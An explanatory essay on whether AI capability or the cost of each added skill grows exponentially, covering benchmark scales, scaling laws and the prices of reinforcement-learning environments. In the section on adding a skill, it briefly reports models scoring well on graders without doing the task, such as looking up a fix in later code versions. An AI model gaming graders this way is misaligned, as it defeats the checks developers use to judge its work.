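# Does AI capability grow exponentially, or only the cost of each added skill?

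## What "exponential" means for capability and for cost

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly, while the money, computing power and data that companies use to build them have grown exponentially. People disagree about how the two are related. Some think capability itself is growing exponentially, or faster. Others think each further skill costs more than the last, so a system able to do nearly everything people do could be exponentially expensive. A third group thinks exponentially growing inputs produce only steady gains. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "exponential" to mean several different things.

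A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. It grows linearly when it adds the same amount each period, as in 1, 2, 3, 4. Either kind of growth can be fast or slow. A savings account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially, while the distance covered by a rocket at constant speed grows linearly. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where 1, 10 and 100 are equally spaced.

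A skill is the ability to do one kind of task to a stated standard. How many skills a system has depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Translation is a single skill, or several thousand if every pair of languages and every type of document counts separately. Coverage avoids part of this problem by measuring the share of needed tasks that a system can do, weighted by how often the tasks occur or by their economic value. Suppose a help desk receives 100 kinds of request, and ten of them make up 80% of the messages. A system that handles only those ten has a tenth of the skills and 80% coverage by frequency. Its coverage by value may be much lower if the other 90 kinds include the disputes over large contracts. The marginal cost of a skill is what a developer must spend on computing, data and labour to add one more.

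### Four claims that share a word

People who call AI progress exponential, or deny that it is, may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Capability grows exponentially over time. Some measure of what systems can do multiplies by a fixed factor each year.
2. Inputs grow exponentially over time. Spending, data or computing power ("compute") multiplies by a fixed factor each year.
3. Gains are logarithmic in inputs. Each multiplication of the input adds the same amount to the output: C = k log X + b, where C is capability, X is the input, and k and b are constants.
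4. Each new skill costs a fixed multiple of the last. If the first skill costs c and the multiple is r, then skill number n costs c × r^(n−1).

Claims about capability growth and input growth describe change over time, whereas claims about logarithmic gains and rising skill costs describe what a given amount of spending buys. Whether the latter are true doesn't depend on budgets changing.

Suppose a score rises 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows tenfold a year. Starting at 100, the score rises in a straight line to 115 after three years, while compute multiplies by 1,000. If compute then only doubles each year, the score gains about 1.5 points a year. Someone watching only the score might conclude that research had stalled, even though each tenfold increase in compute still adds 5 points. For this score to grow exponentially, compute would have to grow faster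 than exponentially.

Rising skill costs lead to much the same arithmetic. If the first skill costs $1,000 and each one costs twice the last, the tenth costs $512,000 and the twentieth about $524 million. A budget ten times larger buys only three or four more skills. The number of skills is then logarithmic in spending, so this claim is a version of logarithmic gains with output counted in skills. It is harder to test because someone has to decide where one skill ends and the next begins, and in what order developers add them. Much also depends on how fast the cost rises, which the word "exponential" doesn't specify. If each skill costs 1% more than the last instead of 100% more, the same tenfold budget increase eventually buys about 231 more skills.

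### Why the unit decides the shape

Exponential growth is defined by ratios, and ratios need a scale with a true zero. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) uses temperature to explain this. Celsius has equal intervals, so going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Kelvin starts at absolute zero, so 2 K is twice as hot as 1 K. Dollars, computing operations and hours also have a true zero, so it is clear what it means for spending to double.

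Benchmark scores are harder to interpret. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, so a score of 20% means twice as many correct answers as a score of 10%. It doesn't necessarily mean twice the ability at mathematics or programming, which is what most people want to know, because a benchmark's designers can change how scores relate to ability by including many tasks of similar difficulty. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A sudden rise of 20 percentage points there could reflect a broad improvement in mathematics, or it could mean that the model acquired one missing skill that 60 similar problems all depended on.

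In spring 2025, two participants on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether the same test scores showed exponential growth. One argued that AI progress did not look like a fast exponential, citing ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. Most of OpenAI's models had scored zero on it and even the newest were below 5%, so a chart of the scores would be mostly a flat line. The other replied that exponential growth looks flat at first. OpenAI's o1 had scored 0.8% and its o3 had scored 4% about a year later, which this participant counted as roughly two doublings in a year, or four times the pace of Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years). But the participant also cautioned against forecasting from so few points.

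Both had their arithmetic right, since a rise from 0.8% to 4% is a fivefold increase and also a gain of 3.2 percentage points. Measured in odds, the gain was large. The odds against the model solving a puzzle fell from about 124:1 to 24:1, and the same roughly fivefold improvement would take a model from 50% to 84%. The scores alone don't show which of these measures tracks ability. The joke about infinite growth is fair, because ratios near the bottom of a test depend mostly on where the designers happened to put the bottom.

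### How the time horizon and the ECI are built

Two measures dominate the argument about the shape of progress, and both use odds of this kind. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly from software and machine-learning work. The shortest take a person a few seconds (picking out the shell script from four file names), and the longest take many hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length, and used their own estimates for 21 tasks. They ran each AI model about eight times on every task, scored every run as a success or a failure, and fitted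 this curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model's probability of success is one half. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to log h against the models' release dates. A straight line in log h means that h grows exponentially, and in their fit it doubled about every seven months.

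Hours are a natural unit, but people often misread them. They measure the human labour that a model can replace half the time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that a four-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for four hours, since models usually finish much faster than people do. Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation. The hours depend on whose work is timed. On a set of METR's programming tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A constant factor of that kind would shift every model's horizon but would not change the doubling time.

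The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model estimated from results on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They collected 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and looked for the numbers that best reproduce all of them through one equation:

score = σ(s × (C − d))

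C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is a slope, which is steep when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models were run on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit allows comparisons even between models that share no benchmark. It doesn't determine a zero or a unit, since adding a constant to every C and every d changes no predicted score. Epoch AI therefore sets them by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. For the same reason, it isn't meaningful to say that the ECI is growing exponentially, whatever the data look like.

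The two equations are nearly the same. C sits in one where log h sits in the other, so if both methods pick up the same underlying ability, equal additions to the index go with equal multiplications of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues checked this on models that had both measurements and found a good fit (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect) between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. When the ECI launched, according to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Adding that conversion to the earlier example, with an invented starting horizon of one hour, gives the following:

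| Year | Compute (relative) | Index score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 10 | 105 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 1,000 | 115 | 8 hours |
| 4 | 10,000 | 120 | 16 hours |

The same imaginary models improve linearly on the index and exponentially on the time horizon. It is therefore correct to describe them in terms of exponential capability, exponential inputs or logarithmic gains, provided that the unit is named each time. Returns are poor by either measure, since using 10,000 times the compute added only 20 points to the index and made the time horizon 16 times longer.

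The regular doubling of time horizons over the years is an empirical finding, not just a product of the formula, because release dates play no part in fitting the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The formula does assume that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted METR's data on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. They found the assumption close to true except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizon estimates for individual models also depend on the analysis. One correction, described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026),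 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Lewis argues that neither scale is a privileged measure of capability itself, and he seems right. He suspects that the exponential is partly a fact about people, because the time a person needs explodes as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability would show up as exponential gains in hours. If hours were the true measure, he adds, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. He also criticizes the index, because its equal steps come from the choice of the logistic curve, and other curves can fit the scores just as well. Epoch AI maintains that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but grants that other things people care about need not rise linearly with it. The index has not followed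 one straight line over time either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places a sharp upward bend in April 2024. Evidence can still support or refute the claim that the length of software task that models can do is doubling, but the claim that "capability is doubling" can't be tested until someone supplies a unit.

### The scaling law and three kinds of spending

The time horizon and the ECI describe finished models. For the training itself, developers watch a more basic number, the loss, which is the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the scale of training, and a common form, which goes back to work at DeepMind in 2022, is

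loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants A and B scale the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. The exponents a and b, both positive, set how quickly that extra loss shrinks as N and D grow. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from many training runs of different sizes.

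If a = 1/3, chosen here for easy arithmetic, halving the term A/N^a requires a model eight times as large, and halving it again requires one 64 times the original size. Each halving removes less error than the one before, and E stays fixed. Returns therefore diminish faster than with logarithmic gains, where each doubling of the input adds the same amount. However, the formula covers only prediction error, and a small drop in loss might come with a large change in what a model can do or almost none. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which has a clear unit and some connection with intelligence, but halving a person's reaction time wouldn't be taken to mean that their intelligence had doubled.

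An AI system costs money at three stages: pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. The formula describes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict tokens across a huge body of text. Compute for this stage grows roughly with N times D, so making both ten times larger costs about a hundred times as much. RL usually comes next. The model attempts tasks in an environment, such as a simulated workplace or a problem set, a grader marks the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good marks. Developers pay for the compute used in these attempts and for the people who build the environments and graders. METR notes that anything a computer can grade automatically can serve as an environment. Inference, which means running the finished model, costs money on every use, and more if the model reasons at length before answering.

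Pretraining and RL are one-off costs for each model, while inference costs grow with use. A developer can sometimes trade one for the other, either by training the model in a skill or by letting a model with less training in it reason for longer each time. Pretraining improves many abilities together, so it is hard to say what any one of them cost. An RL environment for a skill such as processing insurance claims has a known budget and purpose, so the marginal cost of a skill is easier to find in RL.

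## The case that each added skill costs more than the last

Developers used to get new abilities in bundles, by training a larger model on more of the internet. Much of the recent gain has come from RL, where they buy practice material for one kind of work at a time. Several writers think that covering everything people do in this way would be ruinously expensive. Their arguments differ, but put together they run roughly like this:

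1. Current AI systems become good mainly at what their training lets them practice.
2. Developers used the cheap practice material first. They started with text from the internet and moved on to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.
3. Most remaining skills have no such stock of material, so developers must pay experts to write examples and engineers to build environments and graders.
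4. The marginal cost of a skill therefore rises as the cheap ones run out.
5. People use so many skills that nobody could afford to cover nearly all of them by this route.

These writers object to the present method, and most expect a better way of learning to replace it eventually. None of them thinks that cost rules out human-level AI forever.

### Four versions of the argument

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that came from data. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes to a larger data set that closely matches the abilities people test. AI companies now pay doctors and PhDs to write out questions and reasoning, and they train models on near-exact copies of popular websites. Millidge calls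 this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", referring to the programs of the 1970s and 1980s whose makers wrote specialists' rules into code by hand. He expects that covering every human skill this way would be enormously expensive and take a very long time. Still, this made him expect human-level AI only slightly later, and he admits that he is arguing from experience without detailed evidence.

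As a test, he also proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of this test, using a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and better models a 3.7-fold increase. This supports Millidge's general claim about data. But the data improved mostly through better filtering of web text, which is cheap, and the experiment included no expert-written data. The gains from filtering may also be smaller for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text.

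In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) infers from AI companies' purchases that they don't expect models will soon learn on the job as people do. A whole supply chain now builds environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if that kind of learning were close. He recounts a dinner where a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this answer misses why employers value people, who don't need a separate training pipeline for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task. He grants that it makes sense to train a model once in common tools and share the result with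 every copy, but he worries about skills that only one company needs, or that someone needs only this week.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the idea that automating AI research would quickly produce superhuman ability at everything. He argues that models need practice, and that learning faster from data wouldn't help with most work because the data doesn't exist. The internet is full of advice about negotiating but has few records of the moves in actual negotiations, whereas a public archive of code contains the work itself. He doesn't think simulation would fill the gap, because researchers can't tell whether a simulated task resembles work they don't yet understand, and customers reveal what they want only by choosing. Models would therefore have to learn by working in the economy, so adding skills would require time and access to real work as well as money.

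Reed guesses that without the internet, today's progress in coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labor. At $111 an hour, the average that the data company Mercor pays its experts, ten billion hours would cost about $1.1 trillion.

The most confident version comes from Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, who puts the chance of human-level general AI before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. Bouchard gives five reasons:

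- RL can't scale much further, for physical reasons (this relies on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord).
- Models can't learn from video the way they learn from text.
- Data for many skills, such as psychotherapy, is missing.
- Having a skill in a changing world means adapting quickly from little data.
- Models generalize so poorly that no language model had produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field.

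Bouchard's premise that not one example of a novel idea existed no longer holds. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the others may contain errors, but one example is enough to contradict the premise. The prediction that RL was nearly exhausted also looks wrong so far. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes all of the improvement between Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, both released in 2026, to post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes RL. The physical limits may still arrive later. On learning from demonstration, Patel (2026) observes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that millions of hours of recordings have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work. The missing data and the need to adapt matter most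 for cost, and mathematical proofs and better RL scores do not resolve either problem.

### How developers add a skill

ChinaTalk gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slide decks. The developer asks a data vendor for a copy of PowerPoint that the model can operate. The vendor has its engineers build the copy and hires consultants and designers to write a rubric for judging slides. The model then makes many decks. Most are poor at first, but they improve as the model trains on the grades.

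For *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*, Barber and Denain (2026) interviewed 18 people at environment startups, smaller AI companies and leading AI companies. A task here is an instruction plus a grader. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one.

A task is only useful if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. In a common RL method called GRPO, the model attempts each task many times, and training compares each attempt with the others:

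advantage = grade of this attempt − average grade of the group

(The original version also divides by the spread of the grades.) Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a pass is graded 1 and a failure 0, and 16 of 64 attempts pass. The average grade is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 64 attempts pass or all 64 fail, every grade equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing, though the developer has still paid for 64 attempts.

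Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to pass a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, 64 attempts all fail about 27% of the time. At 0.1%, they all fail 94% of the time. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Practice material therefore has to suit a particular model, and it goes out of date as models improve. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from September 2026, describes a mathematician who writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years. He gives them to the latest ChatGPT and gets the answer within half an hour.

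Graders are expensive too, because models find ways to score well without doing the task. In one coding environment, a model could look up the fix in later versions of the same code. Engineers may need many rounds of revision to remove such loopholes. One founder told Barber and Denain that quality control was a bigger bottleneck than finding experts.

AI developers avoided much of this expense for coding because programmers had already written the problems, solutions and graders for their own reasons. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026; Patel is at the research firm SemiAnalysis) describes an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public code. It kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests, used a language model to work out how to install each program, and ran the tests before and after the fix. That left 21,336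 usable tasks. Most office work has no comparable supply of existing problems, solutions and graders.

### What environments and tasks cost

*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), published in November by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, reports what AI companies in China pay for records of people working. Its figures, converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, are below with the American ones from January.

| What the developer buys | Typical price | Source |
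|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One unusually complex software task | $20,000 (rare) | Barber and Denain |
| One record of a user's actions, China | $150 to $440 | 硅星人 |
| One complete record of a piece of work, China | $1,500 | 硅星人 |

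At these prices, a rough estimate for one skill, using a copied product with 300 tasks, runs from $80,000 ($20,000 plus 300 × $200) to $900,000 ($300,000 plus 300 × $2,000). An exclusive deal, which keeps the material from competitors, costs four or five times as much as a shared one.

Training on each task also requires compute, which Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated at about $2,400 per task in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed five training runs per task, 64 attempts per run, and a price of $15 per million tokens, which was the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time. They also assumed that each attempt would soon use 500,000 tokens. With the 100,000 tokens per attempt that they were seeing then, the total would have been $480. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL environments, and they use the estimate to argue that AI companies should pay more for each task. A post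 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, put the compute for a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, though a reader replied that this was too low by a factor of 10 or 100.

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. That is still small compared with the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* argues instead that human data probably costs more than training compute. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as compute, since a company's research budget pays for many experiments besides the final training runs.

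Spending has kept growing through 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than a year earlier, and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts. These figures come from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Mercor's chief executive told Fast Company that AI companies wanted three to four times as much expert work as it could supply, Dagens PS reports. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with work on which nobody has yet tested a model. Foody runs Mercor, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. Chinese buyers, at least, seem to be getting more selective. The outlet 硅星人 describes AI companies calculating the return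 on each purchase and blacklisting suppliers of messy data.

### How much data people and models need

Skills would cost much less to add if models could learn them from a few examples. Patel estimates in a 2026 essay that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference close to a million-fold, but that is the top of the range, and 10 trillion tokens would make it 50,000-fold. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and even after counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, Patel puts self-driving cars three or four orders of magnitude behind. Bouchard cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. A professional who played 16 hours a day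 from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of playing time.

Patel doubts that evolution did most of the training for people, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes by his count and a leading model takes up terabytes. (At two bits per letter, the genome is closer to 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) He adds that evolution wouldn't explain why models need so much data for later skills. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but by his account even a pretrained model needs example answers and rubrics from hundreds of experts for each new skill.

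Larger models do learn more from the same amount of text, so size might seem a way out. Patel replies that, with the constants from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed only about tenfold. The scaling law makes this easy to check. When a developer divides compute between model size and data in the best way, the model-size term A/N^a equals b/a times the data term B/D^b. An infinite N removes the model-size term. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a without raising the loss, so the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

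(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The Chinchilla paper's exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, give a factor of about 8.5. If both exponents were 1/3, the factor would be exactly 8. So Patel's figure is about right, and it doesn't depend on the model's starting size.

This result assumes that the developer split compute optimally between model size and training text, which developers usually don't do. They train smaller models on extra text because smaller models cost less to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts the excess at up to 100 times. If that means 100 times as much text per parameter, increasing model size would help more, and the same formula allows a saving of about 200-fold. This is still less than the thousands-fold to millions-fold advantage that Patel attributes to people. However, the law covers only text prediction, so it can't be used to work out how many graded attempts a new skill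 needs in RL.

Patel himself points out that training can waste a lot of data and still be profitable, because a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. This works for common skills like using spreadsheets, but much less well for rare ones like working with one laboratory's slides. The cost of covering nearly every skill therefore depends on how much of the economy consists of rare ones.

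### The precedent of Cyc

People have tried to cover human knowledge piece by piece before. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by having people write it down in formal logic, including obvious facts such as that a person can't be in two places at once. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million and held some 30 million assertions, according to commonly cited estimates. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, but it never did.

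On those figures, each piece took less work than planned. Lenat had budgeted for about 700 rules per person-year, and the project managed about 15,000 assertions per person-year, although rules and assertions aren't quite the same and the later ones may have been simpler. The problem was the number of pieces, which grew to 120 times the estimate and still wasn't enough.

RL differs from Cyc in ways that should help. Cyc could only combine its assertions by logic, while a model trained on examples can pick up habits that nobody wrote down. Far more money is also going into RL. Mercor's six-month revenue was about three times what Cyc cost over four decades, before adjusting for inflation.

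### Whether the cost is actually rising

The fourth premise, that the marginal cost of a skill rises, is the weakest. The prices above are all from one time. To show a rise, someone would need the cost of each skill in the order a developer added them, all to the same standard, and AI companies don't publish such records. Growing budgets don't show a rise either, because Mercor's revenue could have risen by 70% at unchanged prices if customers bought more. The Chinese prices from November 2026 fall mostly within January's American range for a task, but they are for a different product in a different market.

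Even a rise in the price of tasks would be hard to interpret, because it could happen without any change in how hard the remaining skills are. Erdil and colleagues predicted a rise from about $500 to a few thousand dollars within a year, because companies would use more compute on each task and wouldn't want to waste it on a bad one.

Developers may not buy the cheapest skills first. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers look for work that is valuable and easy to measure. Some costs also fall as developers add skills. Kourabi and Patel note that developers buy a website copy once and reuse it for later models, and can combine copies of Slack, a browser and a code editor into new kinds of task. Kourabi and Patel also suspect that Anthropic deals with more than a dozen vendors partly to push prices down.

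There is some evidence of rising costs. ChinaTalk considers the first half of the improvement in a skill much easier than the last half, and the mathematician's trouble finding problems that ChatGPT can't solve fits this. But both examples concern improving one skill, not adding new ones. Reed's own evidence suggests that each new skill costs the same amount. He cites Mechanize's description of one engineer spending a week on each environment, to fix one failure seen in a leading model. If a week is always enough, the cost grows linearly with the number of failures fixed.

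Even an exponential rise in cost could be slow. If developers really did buy in order of price, and the price of a task rose from $200 to $2,000 over the next thousand skills, each skill would cost only 0.23% more than the one before.

Patel and Reed's argument could hold even if every skill cost the same to add. If each laboratory's slides and each company's habits count as separate skills, and they keep changing, covering them all could be infeasible. Others reply that a well-funded training pipeline could keep adding skills until it had covered most jobs, especially if each skill made the next easier to learn.

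## The case that exponential inputs buy only steady gains

Another argument for expecting slower progress, which doesn't require counting skills, is that each tenfold increase in compute yields roughly the same improvement as the last. On this view, AI has kept improving because companies kept multiplying their spending on it, and progress will slow when they no longer can.

Toby Ord, the philosopher whose estimates Bouchard relied on, set out the main version of this argument in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. He agrees that AI has improved impressively, but thinks the gains are poor for the resources used. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. People noticed the improvement each time, but Ord points out that they would expect to notice a 70-fold increase in resources in any other field.

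### Ord's reading of the charts

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The chart plots compute on a logarithmic scale, and accuracy rises in a nearly straight line. Ord points out that equal gains in accuracy therefore require exponentially more compute, which computer scientists usually take as a sign that a method is close to brute force.

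The best-known scaling charts come from a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Both axes are logarithmic, so any power law appears as a straight line, and the charts are cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner. Ord notes that the slope on the page therefore tells the reader nothing. The numbers on the axes are more useful. In the fit for compute, the loss L falls as

L = k × C^(−0.05)

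where C is compute and k is a constant. To halve the loss, a developer needs (C₂/C₁)^0.05 = 2, so

C₂/C₁ = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Ord's rounded exponents for data and parameters imply that it takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters. He told 80,000 Hours that developers had managed one such halving, that the next would take another millionfold increase in compute, and that a third would probably be "game over".

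Returns under this power law are only slightly worse than logarithmic. If the loss starts at 3, three successive tenfold increases in compute lower it to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12. Over any range of compute that a company could afford, the power law is hard to distinguish from a logarithmic curve.

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 changes the picture more than Ord allows. He says it makes matters worse, because its line for compute bends away from a power law, and more compute is needed than a power law would predict. The bend comes from E, the fixed term in the scaling law. The paper put E at about 1.69, so by its fit a model with a loss of 3 could never reach 1.5. The part of the loss that training can remove behaves much better. If a developer divides compute between model size and data in the best way, that part falls as compute to the power

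−ab/(a + b) = −(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ −0.15

and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. It seems odd to count E as error, since a perfect model would have it too. The famous million therefore overstates how hard it is to remove avoidable errors, although a 90-fold increase for each halving is still expensive.

These laws have been reliable so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the relationship between compute and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that it is an observed regularity that could break down. What the laws imply for particular skills is less clear. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar compute differ widely in reasoning and in following instructions, partly because developers choose different data and post-training.

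### Steady progress over time

If returns to compute are logarithmic, progress stays steady while compute grows exponentially, and it slows but doesn't stop when compute grows more slowly. A commenter in one online discussion expected the surge in funding to run out between 2029 and 2032, leaving mainly the falling price of computing to drive compute growth. The commenter guessed that progress would then be a third as fast, so a gain like that of the previous two and a half years would take about eight years. With logarithmic returns, progress would slow that much if compute growth fell from fourfold to about 1.6-fold a year.

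Ord reports Epoch AI's estimate that training compute was growing fourfold a year. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, so effective compute grew about 12-fold a year. With Kaplan's exponent, the growth in training compute alone halves the loss in ten years, and adding the better algorithms shortens that to about five and a half.

Ord gives algorithms little credit because he thinks they only lower the constant in front of a bad scaling relationship. That is fair for any single improvement. But if researchers find new ways to cut the required compute by two-thirds every year, the reductions compound just as growth in compute does, without requiring three times as many data centers. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) bases its account of progress on this. So even if steady gains require exponentially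 growing inputs, budgets don't always have to grow exponentially.

By February 2026 Ord had made his forecast more cautious. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he expected perhaps a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought scaling would become roughly half as important to progress as it had been since 2020. He also allowed that developers might keep finding new things to scale, in which case the long-run trend could continue as a stack of S-curves.

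### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) matters most for this forecast because developers turned to it as gains from larger pretraining runs became harder to get. In October 2025, Ord used OpenAI's charts to estimate how well RL scales, because the company had published little data.

The o1 announcement had one panel plotting accuracy against RL compute and another plotting it against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord read both as covering about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was half as steep, so he estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, was roughly consistent with that estimate, with accuracy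 rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

Ord included pretraining by using estimates from Jones in 2021 and from Epoch AI that increasing inference compute 1,000-fold improves performance about as much as increasing training compute 100-fold. Training compute grows roughly 100-fold from one GPT generation to the next.

| Improvement | More pretraining | More inference | More RL |
|---|---|---|---|
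| AIME accuracy from 20% to 80% | no estimate | 100× | 10,000× |
| One GPT generation | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

The early gains from RL added little to the cost of training, because RL began at about 1% of that cost. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached equal spending in July 2025. Ord concluded that another millionfold increase in RL was not feasible, so RL could not produce a gain equal to even one more GPT generation.

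The table's figure of one million depends heavily on RL needing twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, six instead of three. If RL needed only one and a half times as many, the figure would be about 30,000. The slopes also come from one company's models on one type of exam, and o3 may have differed from o1 in its data and methods as well as its compute.

Ord gives a separate argument for expecting RL to be inefficient in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, every token gives the model information to learn from, which Ord estimates at no more than 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of training. In RL with pass-or-fail grading, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt can run to 10,000 tokens or, for long tasks, over a million. He estimates that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000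 times less information for the same compute.

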